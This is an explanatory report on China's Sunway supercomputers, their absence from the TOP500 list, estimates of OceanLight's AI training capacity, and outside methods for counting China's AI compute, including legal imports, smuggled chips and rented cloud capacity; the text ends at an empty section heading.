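# Sunway supercomputers and the measurement of China's AI compute

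## What are the Sunway machines, and why did they disappear from the public ranking?

Sunway is a family of Chinese supercomputers that run on processors designed in China. A supercomputer connects many thousands of processors through a fast network so they can work on a single problem. Governments have mostly bought these machines for scientific work, such as forecasting weather or simulating nuclear weapons. One Sunway machine, TaihuLight, led the public ranking of the world's fastest computers in 2016 and 2017. Its successor, OceanLight, was reportedly more than ten times as fast in 2021, but its operators have never entered it in the ranking.

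The gap in the ranking matters for estimating China's computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train most large AI models on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), but OceanLight has none, so its usefulness for AI is hard to judge from its reputation as a scientific machine. Nobody outside China knows how many other large machines the country has left out. Even a full list would not give China's total AI compute, because much of it sits in company data centers that never took part in the ranking.

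### Speed, precision and the ranking

The usual measure of computing speed is floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. One petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second, and one exaFLOP/s is 10^18. An "exascale" machine reaches one exaFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers.

The bits matter because a machine's speed depends heavily on its precision, meaning how exactly it stores each number. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 systems, compares this to writing a sum as either $15,228,349,053.84 or $15 billion. The short form takes less memory and less work. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits. AI developers mostly used 32 bits until the 2010s, moved to 16 late in that decade, and have since been moving towards 8. Makers of AI chips responded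 by adding circuits that speed up low-precision arithmetic far more than 64-bit arithmetic, so a machine's speed at one precision is now a poor guide to its speed at the other.

Analysts often express AI computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. This unit, the H100-equivalent, has no standard definition, and Pilz and colleagues use two in the same paper. In one table, they divide a system's peak 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed. Elsewhere, they divide the system's highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is about twice its 16-bit speed. Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 older Nvidia chips that run no faster below 16 bits, has 3,492 H100-equivalents under the first definition and about 1,750 under the second.

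The public ranking, the TOP500, orders supercomputers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. It has appeared since 1993, now every June and November. To enter, an operator submits the result of Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a very large system of linear equations. Jack Dongarra, the computer scientist who introduced Linpack, co-founded the list. Each entry gives the machine's measured speed, theoretical peak speed, processor type, number of cores, site and usually power draw. Entry is voluntary, and companies have little reason to take part because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, a Linpack run ties up a machine and engineers that could be training AI models or serving customers.

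### From TaihuLight to OceanLight

TaihuLight took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2016 with 93 petaFLOP/s on Linpack, out of a peak of 125. *China Races Ahead in TOP500 Supercomputer List, Ending US Supremacy* (Feldman, 2016) reported that this was more than the next five machines combined. TaihuLight displaced another Chinese machine, Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, which had led since 2013 with 33 petaFLOP/s. On the same list, China overtook the United States for the first time in both number of systems and combined speed. Ten years earlier, China had 28 systems on the list, none in the top 30.

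Feldman cautioned that many of the new Chinese entries in these counts came from internet service providers and unnamed companies that had run Linpack on their own clusters, and that many of those clusters probably did no day-to-day scientific computing. American companies had entered similar machines.

The National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, a city west of Shanghai, houses TaihuLight. The Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center designs the processors. "Sunway" is an English form of the Chinese name Shenwei, and both forms appear in the names of companies and institutes connected to the project.

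OceanLight uses a later processor from the same line. Outsiders know about it mainly because Chinese scientists ran programs on it and published the results, sometimes as entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, the chief award for supercomputing work. Those papers showed that the machine existed and was in use, but the teams chose which applications to present, as the trade publication The Next Platform noted in November 2021.

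### How the submissions stopped

American restrictions on Chinese supercomputing began while China was still climbing the public ranking. Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers* dates their start to 2015, when the United States cut off access to Intel processors and other hardware. The Commerce Department did this by adding the university and the national centers behind the Tianhe machines to its Entity List, a register of organizations to which exports need a license. In June 2019 it added Sugon, a large supercomputer maker, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which had worked on the Sunway line.

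The US extended the restrictions to the rest of the Sunway project on April 8, 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) covers seven organizations, including the Wuxi center, the Shanghai chip designer and Sunway Microelectronics in Chengdu. The bureau's stated reason is that they obtained American goods for activities that support China's military, its military modernization or its weapons of mass destruction programs. The rule requires a license for every item under US export regulations, with no exceptions, and officials refuse applications by default.

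By then China had apparently built two exascale machines. The Next Platform reported that a Sunway system and a system using processors from the Chinese firm Phytium had both passed one exaFLOP/s on Linpack in March 2021, a month before the new listings. If so, they were the first in the world to do it, more than a year before the first American exascale machine, Frontier, entered the TOP500 in mid-2022. The operators submitted neither result to the TOP500. The Next Platform did not name its sources, and no one has published the test records.

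The halt became public the next year. The South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* reports that an unnamed Chinese scientist involved in the work told the newspaper that supplying data to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely". It attributes the change to "trade frictions" with the United States. At least 12 Chinese supercomputing organizations were on the export blacklist by then.

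Later accounts disagree by up to six years about when China stopped submitting results. insideHPC gives 2017. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) says that China had submitted no Linpack result since 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts the halt at around 2021, Pilz and colleagues at 2022, and a Reuters story carried by The Standard (2026) at 2023. Much of the disagreement disappears when each date is matched to the machines it could apply to.

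China as a whole cannot have stopped submitting systems in 2017, because its count on the list rose from 219 to 227 in the second half of 2019, as CDRinfo reported at the time. China's run in first place did end in 2017. The 2019 date also looks too early if it covers every Chinese operator, because Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, said in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* in 2022 that some universities were still sending data. Tom's Hardware's date refers to China's *fastest* systems, and it fits the two machines tested in March 2021. The 2022 date comes from the South China Morning Post's reports of a halt at research institutions. Reuters seems to have meant the last Chinese entries of any kind, since it described the June 2026 listing as the country's first in three years.

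Most likely, China withheld its flagship machines from 2021, its research institutions had largely stopped submitting systems by 2022, and the few other submissions ended by about 2023. The number of Chinese systems on the list fell more slowly than submissions did, because an old entry stays until faster machines push it out or its owner retires it. By November 2026 the number was 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

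| TOP500 list | Chinese systems | US systems | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 167 | 165 | Feldman |
| 2017 | 202 | 143 | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 | CDRinfo |
| June 2022 | 173 | 126 | South China Morning Post |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 | Xinhua |

### Explanations for the silence

No Chinese official has publicly explained the decision. Most observers favor the explanation that operators, or the government above them, wanted to avoid drawing further American sanctions. The best-placed named source for this is Dongarra, who told the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, that Chinese colleagues had said they were not permitted to submit. He connected this with worry about new restrictions. His account is second-hand and the colleagues remain anonymous, but it agrees with what the unnamed scientist told the *South China Morning Post*.

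Dongarra's remarks about the machines' speed deserve more caution than his remarks about the ban. In 2022 he said the organizers had received no benchmark runs from OceanLight or Tianhe-3 (the Phytium machine) and that "their performance remains a mystery". In the later interview he said the Chinese "have machines that are faster" than American ones. Scientific papers and conversations with colleagues had persuaded him, but the organizers had still received no Linpack submission.

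Zhou doubted that there was an order from the top, because some universities were still taking part. The two accounts could both be true if the ban covered national centers but not universities or companies, though no source confirms that.

The Next Platform collected other, unconfirmed theories from unnamed laboratory leaders in the United States, Japan and Europe. Some suspected that China did not want to take first place and then lose it within months to Frontier, which was widely expected on the November 2021 list. Another theory was that China, after spending heavily to be first, could now make the contest less valuable by leaving it. The Next Platform first heard of the results in April 2021, from someone at a Chinese facility who was already unhappy that the work would go unrecognized. The decision therefore probably came early, perhaps before the April listings took effect. This is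 only weak evidence against the sanctions theory, because operators already knew what to expect from the listings of 2015 and 2019.

Some of the secrecy extends to China's domestic ranking, a list of the country's top 100 machines published by the Chinese Society of Computer Science. The top entry, according to insideHPC, was an unnamed system with 160,000 processors and 620 petaFLOP/s. The list included none of the exascale machines that outsiders believe China operates.

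A supercomputing center can stay off the TOP500 without having something to hide. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois does not submit to the list either, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). The Chinese case is unusual because the same centers had competed hard for the top places until shortly before they stopped submitting.

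### A partial return

In June 2026 a Chinese machine again took first place on the TOP500 list. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, scored 2.198 exaFLOP/s on Linpack, about 80 percent of its peak and more than 20 percent ahead of El Capitan, the American nuclear weapons computer that had led the list. LineShine is not a Sunway machine. A team under Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University developed it, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Its 304-core LX2 processors use the Arm design found in most mobile phones. LineShine's owners have not said who designed the LX2, but Jon Peddie Research attributes it to Huawei.

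Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he was surprised by the decision to submit, but not by the speed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation saw the submission as an attempt to persuade the world that export controls do not work. Tom's Hardware offers two further reasons: the project reportedly used no public money, which would make disclosure less politically sensitive, and its all-Chinese design has no foreign parts that Washington could cut off.

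These reasons only partly explain the case of OceanLight, which also runs on a domestically designed processor. Fear of being put on the Entity List does not explain the difference between the two cases either. The April 2021 notice that names the Wuxi center also names the Shenzhen center, and lists "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", the builder of LineShine, as one of the Shenzhen center's aliases. Both centers had been under the same restrictions for five years when the Shenzhen center submitted its machine. The reported difference in funding may matter more, or the Wuxi machines may do more sensitive work, but the public evidence does not settle the question.

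LineShine kept first place in November 2026, and OceanLight was still absent. TOP500 (2026) stated that "No other big system from China was reported" and that the top ten had not changed since June. Fifth place requires only 1.000 exaFLOP/s, so any newly listed exascale system would have appeared in the top ten. The list gained at least one smaller Chinese system, CTyun HPC, from China Telecom's cloud business. It combines processors from Hygon with accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese suppliers. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) noted that Hygon chips had last entered the ranking in November 2018.

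### What a listing would show about AI

LineShine's results show that first place on Linpack is weak evidence of a machine's AI performance. The TOP500 organizers also publish a mixed-precision test, HPL-MxP, in which a machine may do most of the arithmetic with fewer bits and then correct the answer to 64-bit accuracy. LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is 3.6 times its Linpack score, while El Capitan reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s, 9.2 times its own. The American machines Aurora and Frontier came in between. LineShine has only general-purpose processors, without the accelerators that give the other three their large gains.

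A rough conversion into H100-equivalents makes the gap wider. Glenn Lockwood, who compiles technical descriptions of supercomputers, gives the peak speed of each two-processor LineShine node as 120.6 teraFLOP/s (10^12 FLOP/s) at 64 bits and 482.4 at 16 bits. The core count in the TOP500 entry implies 22,680 nodes, which gives about 10.9 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, or some 11,000 H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan at 22 percent of Colossus, the cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips that xAI was running in March 2025, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. El Capitan, in second place, therefore has roughly four times the peak AI speed of LineShine, in first. Colossus has more than four times the peak AI speed of El Capitan and is not on the list.

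Pilz and colleagues give another pair of machines, Japan's Fugaku, built from general-purpose processors, and Microsoft's Eagle, built around H100s. Their Linpack scores are close, at 442 petaFLOP/s for Fugaku and 561 for Eagle in the June 2026 table from TOP500 (2026). But at 8 bits Fugaku peaks at 4.3 exaFLOP/s and Eagle at 29, nearly seven times as much.

The TOP500 also leaves out most of the machines that matter for AI. Goodrich told Reuters that if the big cloud companies submitted their systems, LineShine "would not crack the top five". A country's place on the list therefore reflects what its government laboratories have built and chosen to submit more than the state of its AI industry.

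A TOP500 listing for OceanLight would still be useful because it would give an official core count, a tested 64-bit speed and probably the power draw. An analyst could work out the number of chips from the core count and multiply it by each chip's low-precision speed, much as Pilz and colleagues inferred GPU counts from TOP500 entries for other machines. If the operators also ran the HPL-MxP test, its score would add a measurement at lower precision.

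The result would give a more reliable upper limit on the machine's AI speed, but real training runs fall well short of such limits. The shortfall depends on the network between the chips and on the software. Pilz and colleagues warn that systems built on Chinese chips may lose more speed than most because their programming tools are less mature than Nvidia's. An entry for one machine would also not show how many others like it China has.

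## How much AI training could OceanLight do?

In theory, OceanLight can do about as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as 6,000 Nvidia H100s. When a Chinese team used most of the machine to train very large AI models, it sustained just under a fifth of its peak speed. At that rate, it could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in about four days, but a training run as large as the biggest of 2025 would take about 16 years. These estimates rest on hardware details scattered through scientific papers, because the operators never submitted a TOP500 entry.

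### Rebuilding the machine from papers

Researchers who run a program on a supercomputer normally describe the hardware so that readers can judge the program's speed. An outside analyst mainly needs the number of nodes and the speed of each. A node is one computer in the network, and in OceanLight it has a single SW26010-Pro processor. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of a quantum computer's circuits on 107,520 nodes with 41,932,800 cores, or 390 per processor. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists each processor's peak speed as 13.824 teraFLOP/s at 64-bit precision and 55.296 teraFLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

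These figures are consistent. Of the 390 cores, 384 do most of the arithmetic. Each handles 512 bits at a time, or eight 64-bit numbers. A combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so each core does 16 operations per clock cycle. At 2.25 GHz, 384 cores do exactly 13.824 teraFLOP/s. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* gives a slightly higher figure of 14.03, probably because it includes the other six cores, which would bring the total to 14.04.

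Guesses made without the papers were less reliable. In February 2021, The Next Platform expected the designers to keep the old clock speed and double the number of computing elements. The designers had instead added 50 percent more cores and raised the clock speed by about half. The publication later admitted that it had overlooked architectural details in the Gordon Bell Prize papers from autumn 2021.

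### From one core to the whole machine

The SW26010-Pro has six core groups. Each group contains one managing core, which runs the operating system's threads, and an eight-by-eight grid of computing cores. Each computing core has 256 KB of fast local memory, and programmers must specify in their code which data to copy into it and when. An H100 also lets programmers manage local memory, but its large caches handle much of the traffic automatically, and Nvidia supplies tuned libraries for the rest.

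Each core group has its own 16 GB of DDR4, ordinary server memory, with a bandwidth of 51.2 GB/s. The six groups together have 96 GB and 307.2 GB/s. An H100 has slightly less memory, 80 GB, but its memory chips are stacked beside the processor and deliver about 3,350 GB/s.

A group of 256 nodes forms a "supernode", and a larger network connects the supernodes. Guo and colleagues describe that network as 16:3 oversubscribed, with 48 outgoing links for every 256 nodes. If all 256 nodes send data out of the supernode at once, each gets 19 percent of its full bandwidth. Builders of H100 clusters usually avoid oversubscription on this scale because chips must constantly exchange data during training.

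| | SW26010-Pro | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at 64 bits | 13.8 teraFLOP/s | 67 teraFLOP/s |
| Peak at 16 bits | 55.3 teraFLOP/s | 989 teraFLOP/s |
| Main memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 307 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Chips needed for 5.9 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits | 107,520 | about 6,000 |
| Total memory of those chips | 10.3 petabytes | 0.5 petabytes |

### Peak speed in H100s

Reported node counts differ. Guo and colleagues give 102,400, Liu and colleagues used 107,520, and a speaker at SC21, the 2021 edition of the main supercomputing conference, reported more than 108,960. The differences may reflect spare nodes, repairs or the share of the machine that each team could book. These differences hardly affect the estimate. At 55.296 teraFLOP/s per node, the total is 5.7 exaFLOP/s for 102,400 nodes, 5.9 for 107,520 and 6.0 for the SC21 figure.

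Dividing OceanLight's 16-bit speed by the H100's gives 5,700 to 6,000 H100-equivalents. Using the H100's 8-bit speed halves the result to about 3,000, because the published specifications list no faster 8-bit mode for the Sunway chip. The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit speed therefore changes the estimate far more than the dispute over the number of nodes does.

OceanLight could do much more AI training only if it were a much larger machine. The Next Platform had a hunch that it might extend to 160 cabinets of 1,024 nodes each, which would raise its 16-bit peak to 9.1 exaFLOP/s, equivalent to about 9,200 H100s. None of these papers describes a run on close to that many nodes.

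Two results suggest that the 16-bit peak is real. Liu and colleagues reached 4.4 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision, or 74 percent of the peak for the nodes they used. TechPowerUp (2023) reported that a forthcoming conference talk would claim 5 exaFLOP/s on the HPL-MxP test, which is about 85 percent of peak but well below LineShine's score. Both programs consist mostly of large, regular blocks of arithmetic, which suit the machine better than AI training does.

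### Is memory bandwidth the bottleneck?

Critics of the SW26010-Pro often point to its slow memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's secretive Sunway Pro CPU quadruples performance over its predecessor*, the analysis site Chips and Cheese thinks the chip is good on paper but has several bottlenecks. A reader commenting on The Next Platform's article calculated that the chip has about a sixth of the memory bandwidth per operation of Nvidia's older V100.

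Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations a program must do on each byte it fetches to keep the chip busy. At 64-bit precision, the Sunway chip needs 45 operations per byte and the H100 needs 20, so the criticism is fair for much scientific work. The SC21 speaker called HPCG, a benchmark limited by memory bandwidth, a "severe challenge" for Sunway machines.

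At 16 bits the order reverses, because the H100 gains far more speed from low precision than the Sunway chip does. The Sunway chip needs 180 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100, so it has more memory bandwidth relative to its speed for AI work. The reader who made the criticism had excluded machine learning from it.

Programs can reach 180 operations per byte, but only if the cores share data. AI training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. A processor that keeps a b-by-b block of the result on the chip does b/2 operations per byte of 16-bit input, so it needs a block 360 numbers wide to reach 180. Stored in the usual 32-bit form, that block takes up about 518 KB, twice the local memory of one core. The 64 cores of a group have 16 MB between them, which is more than enough, but the programmer must divide the block among them and arrange for them to pass data to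 one another. The whole chip has 96 MB of on-chip memory, compared with 50 MB in the H100's main cache.

### Many small chips on a thin network

OceanLight loses more from being divided into so many parts. It takes 18 Sunway chips to match one H100, so a full supernode of 256 chips equals only about 14 H100s, fewer than the 16 in two standard eight-GPU servers. Any job too large for one supernode has to use the oversubscribed part of the network.

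Splitting the training data more finely does not solve this. Developers train a language model on batches of tokens (words or pieces of words) and update the model after each batch. GPT-3's batches had 3.2 million tokens. Dividing a batch among 6,000 H100s gives each about 530 tokens, but 107,520 Sunway nodes would get only 30 each. A chip does two operations per token with each two-byte parameter it fetches, so 30 tokens mean 30 operations per byte, far short of 180. The bandwidth shortage then returns because of the number of chips rather than their design.

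Programmers can respond by spreading one copy of the model over several nodes, so each node holds fewer parameters and processes more tokens. The nodes must then exchange intermediate results at every layer, which adds traffic back to the network. Larger batches also help, and recent models use them, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns.

The flame simulation by Guo and colleagues gives an idea of how much efficiency a program loses when it runs on more nodes. The program kept 93 percent of its efficiency when the team increased the size of the problem along with the number of nodes, from 3,072 to 98,304. When the problem stayed the same size, the program ran only 13 times as fast on 32 times as many nodes. A training run with a limited batch size is more like the fixed-size problem, though training and the flame simulation communicate in different ways and these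 figures may not apply to training.

### What the software costs

Guo and colleagues also ran into a problem that would affect many language models. Their neural networks use GELU, a mathematical function that GPT-3 and many similar models apply between layers. The Sunway chip has no special circuits for the kind of function GELU requires. Switching from 32 to 16 bits made the matrix multiplications 4.24 times as fast but cut the networks' total running time by only 29 percent, because GELU took up most of the remaining time. The team replaced GELU with a table of precomputed values. After this and other changes, the networks ran 6.9 times as fast as at the start and reached 40.0 percent of the chip's peak.

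That is a respectable result. The same code reached 40.2 percent on Fugaku and 42.6 percent on a small pilot system with LineShine's LX2 processors. But the team wrote its own neural-network code, without a standard AI framework, and tuned it for each machine. On Nvidia chips, much of this work is already done for developers. Sunway does have a deep-learning framework, swFLOW. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022) used it in *2^1296 Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method*, but they too had to write special routines for their network.

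*CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also indicates that Sunway is hard to program. It tested nine AI models on writing 20 common computing routines for Sunway. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 48 percent right on the first attempt, and four models solved none even with five attempts. The team, which includes a researcher at the Wuxi center, attributes the failures partly to the scarcity of public documentation and example code. However, the test used TaihuLight's chip, which is older than OceanLight's, and engineers in Wuxi presumably have better manuals than the AI models did. Stronger coding models have come out since, so writing Sunway software may be getting easier.

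### BaGuaLu, the large-model test

The main public evidence on training large models with OceanLight dates from 2022. Ma and Zhai's *BaGuaLu* describes a training system built for the whole machine. The system combines tuning inside each node with several ways of dividing the work between nodes. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and other Chinese institutions worked on the project. According to The Next Platform, they used 96,000 nodes with 37.44 million cores.

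BaGuaLu trained models of 14.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, at just over 1 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision. The 96,000 nodes it used have a 16-bit peak of 5.3 exaFLOP/s, so utilization was about 19 percent. Ma and Zhai report speed and capacity, but not a finished model or a quality score. A speed test needs only a few training steps, so the result does not show that anyone trained a model of this size to completion.

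They also put the system's upper limit at 174 trillion parameters, comparable to the number of synapses in a human brain. This is plausible as far as memory is concerned. The 96,000 nodes have 9.2 petabytes, or 53 bytes for each of those parameters, and mixed-precision training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, plus working space. The Next Platform could not see how the machine would hold so many parameters, but it had assumed that 14.5 trillion already filled the memory.

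The parameter count is weak evidence of computing power, because BaGuaLu trains mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The rest take up memory but do no arithmetic for that token. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per *active* parameter per token. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists two examples. DBRX has 132 billion parameters and uses 36 billion for each token, while Kimi K2 has 1,040 billion and uses 32.6 billion. Kimi K2 is therefore about eight times as large but needs slightly less computation per token.

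If all 14.5 trillion parameters were active, a full training run would be impractical. DeepMind researchers suggested in 2022 that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which would take 2.5 × 10^28 operations here, or 800 years at 1 exaFLOP/s. Sparse models can have huge parameter counts and still be trained on modest hardware. In 2021, a 10-trillion-parameter model took only ten days to train on 512 GPUs.

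*BaGuaLu-2* describes a training system that runs on 12,288 GPUs from an unnamed vendor, with a combined peak of 5.9 exaFLOP/s, almost equal to OceanLight's. Jidong Zhai of Tsinghua worked on both this system and the earlier one. He and his colleagues sustained 2.0 exaFLOP/s while training a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, at a reported utilization of 35 percent. The GPU cluster therefore trained about twice as fast as OceanLight with nearly the same peak. Four years of software improvements and a different model account for part of the gap, so the hardware alone probably reduces OceanLight's training speed by less than half.

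### How long would a training run take?

A training run's length is its total operations divided by the sustained speed. The table uses 1 exaFLOP/s, as in the BaGuaLu test, and 2 exaFLOP/s, which assumes that programmers could raise OceanLight's utilization to that of the GPU cluster. OpenAI published the total for GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated the totals for GPT-4 and for Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025. The total for DeepSeek-V3 comes from applying the six-operations rule to its 37 billion active parameters and the 14.8 trillion tokens that its developer reported.

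| Training run | Operations | At 1 exaFLOP/s | At 2 exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.6 days | 1.8 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 38 days | 19 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 16 years | 8 years |

Grok 4 had one of the largest published estimates of training compute for any 2025 model, and the leading models of late 2026 may well have used more. A training run of 10^27 operations would take 32 years at 1 exaFLOP/s. Better software could not make OceanLight fast enough for training on this scale, since even at its theoretical peak it would need 2.7 years to match Grok 4's training compute.

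The middle rows are more realistic. If its operators gave the whole machine to one project, OceanLight could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in five or six weeks. That assumes no long interruptions, which is optimistic with 100,000 nodes, and that the software could maintain BaGuaLu's speed on a model of a different design.

### Neural networks in scientific work

The documented AI work on OceanLight is mostly scientific, and some of it benefits from the machine's strength in 64-bit arithmetic. At that precision, its peak of about 1.5 exaFLOP/s equals that of roughly 22,000 H100s, nearly four times as many as at 16-bit precision.

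Liang and colleagues trained neural networks on nearly 40 million cores to find the lowest-energy states of systems of many interacting quantum particles. They considered 64-bit precision essential because small errors would make the answer wrong. Their largest network had 421,953 parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Most of the computation consisted of running this small network an enormous number of times on different arrangements of particles, which the nodes could do largely independently. The program kept 72 percent of its efficiency when the team spread a fixed problem over more of the machine.

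The 2025 flame simulation used neural networks that the researchers had trained beforehand. It models liquid oxygen and methane burning at very high pressure, as in a rocket engine. One network replaces the slow step-by-step calculation of chemical reactions, and another predicts properties such as density and temperature. Conventional 64-bit code calculates how the fluid moves. Guo and colleagues divided the space into 618 billion cells and ran the simulation on 98,304 nodes at 1.18 exaFLOP/s. That was 21.8 percent of the 16-bit peak, compared with 31.8 percent for the same program on about half of Fugaku, which has much faster memory relative to its computing speed.

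## How do researchers estimate China's AI compute?

Forecasters want a national total for China's AI compute to judge how soon Chinese developers might match American ones. Compute governance researchers, who study how governments can influence AI through the supply of chips, want it so they can tell whether American export controls work. No one publishes a full count, so outsiders have tried three methods: adding up chip sales, working backwards from how much AI people in China use, and converting the totals that Chinese officials announce. Estimates from chip sales and from official totals both fall between 1.6 and 1.9 million H100-equivalents for the stock inside China at the end of 2025. Chinese companies may rent another million abroad.

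### Counting chips

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the ChinaTalk newsletter in April 2026, gives the most detailed public chip count. Its total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of them rented in other countries.

| Origin of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
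| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The lower and upper limits for the total are the sums of the four estimates' lower and upper limits. That makes the range too wide for a 90 percent range, unless all four estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. Zakaria is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

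He converts chips at 8-bit precision. For most of these chips, the result would be much the same at 16 bits because, like the H100, they run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

Legal imports are the most reliable part of the count. Zakaria took most of these numbers from Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Nearly half of the compute comes from the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but they count as only 224,000 H100s because they do arithmetic slowly. The H20 also has unusually high memory bandwidth, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for users. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many users China can serve with these chips.

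Huawei's 1.25 million Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and six smaller suppliers made the rest. Outsiders can estimate fairly well from company reports how many chips these firms have sold, but they have few independent tests of how fast the chips run in practice.

### Smuggled and rented chips

A single court case can change the estimate of how many chips are smuggled. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median of 140,000 chips for 2024. Zakaria used that figure and counted each chip as one H100. For 2025, he ran a simulation that draws each uncertain input at random many thousands of times. Its median was 240,000 H100-equivalents until American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting about $2.5 billion worth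 of Nvidia chips. Adding that case raised the median to 312,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. One starts from the about 282,000 H100-equivalents publicly alleged to have left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raises it to about 530,000 to allow for undetected smuggling.

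The weakest step is estimating the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It chose the central value partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also make up about 90 percent of the alleged total. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

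The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found dozens of sellers, but the assumed sales per seller range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 chips and an upper limit of 2.3 million.

Customs records are separate evidence of large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is roughly $3 billion, which would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. The records cover only one route, may overlap with the known cases, and don't show whether 452,000 or 660,000 is the more accurate estimate.

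The total compute inside China is nearly the same with either smuggling estimate. Epoch AI describes 300,000 H100-equivalents as a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those two channels. Zakaria estimates nearly 1.4 million. Adding each source's smuggling estimate brings the totals to about 1.9 million for Epoch AI and 1.8 million for Zakaria. The two agree partly because Zakaria used Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and Huawei.

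Cloud rental is harder to estimate because it is mostly legal and leaves no customs record. Zakaria added up the known projects and applied a multiplier to account for unreported ones. The most important known project is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. He also asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

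*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents of US compute. The lower bound comes from reported rentals. To get the upper bound, King took the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China, chips owned by companies that do not rent them out, and capacity that American AI developers already use. The upper bound is therefore the amount available for anyone to rent, and is not evidence that Chinese companies rent close to that much. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

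Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that rules on exporting Chinese user data are a bigger obstacle. The reader has the better argument, because the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with one another. If they are all in Johor, their distance from the engineers in Beijing matters little.

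### Working backwards from use

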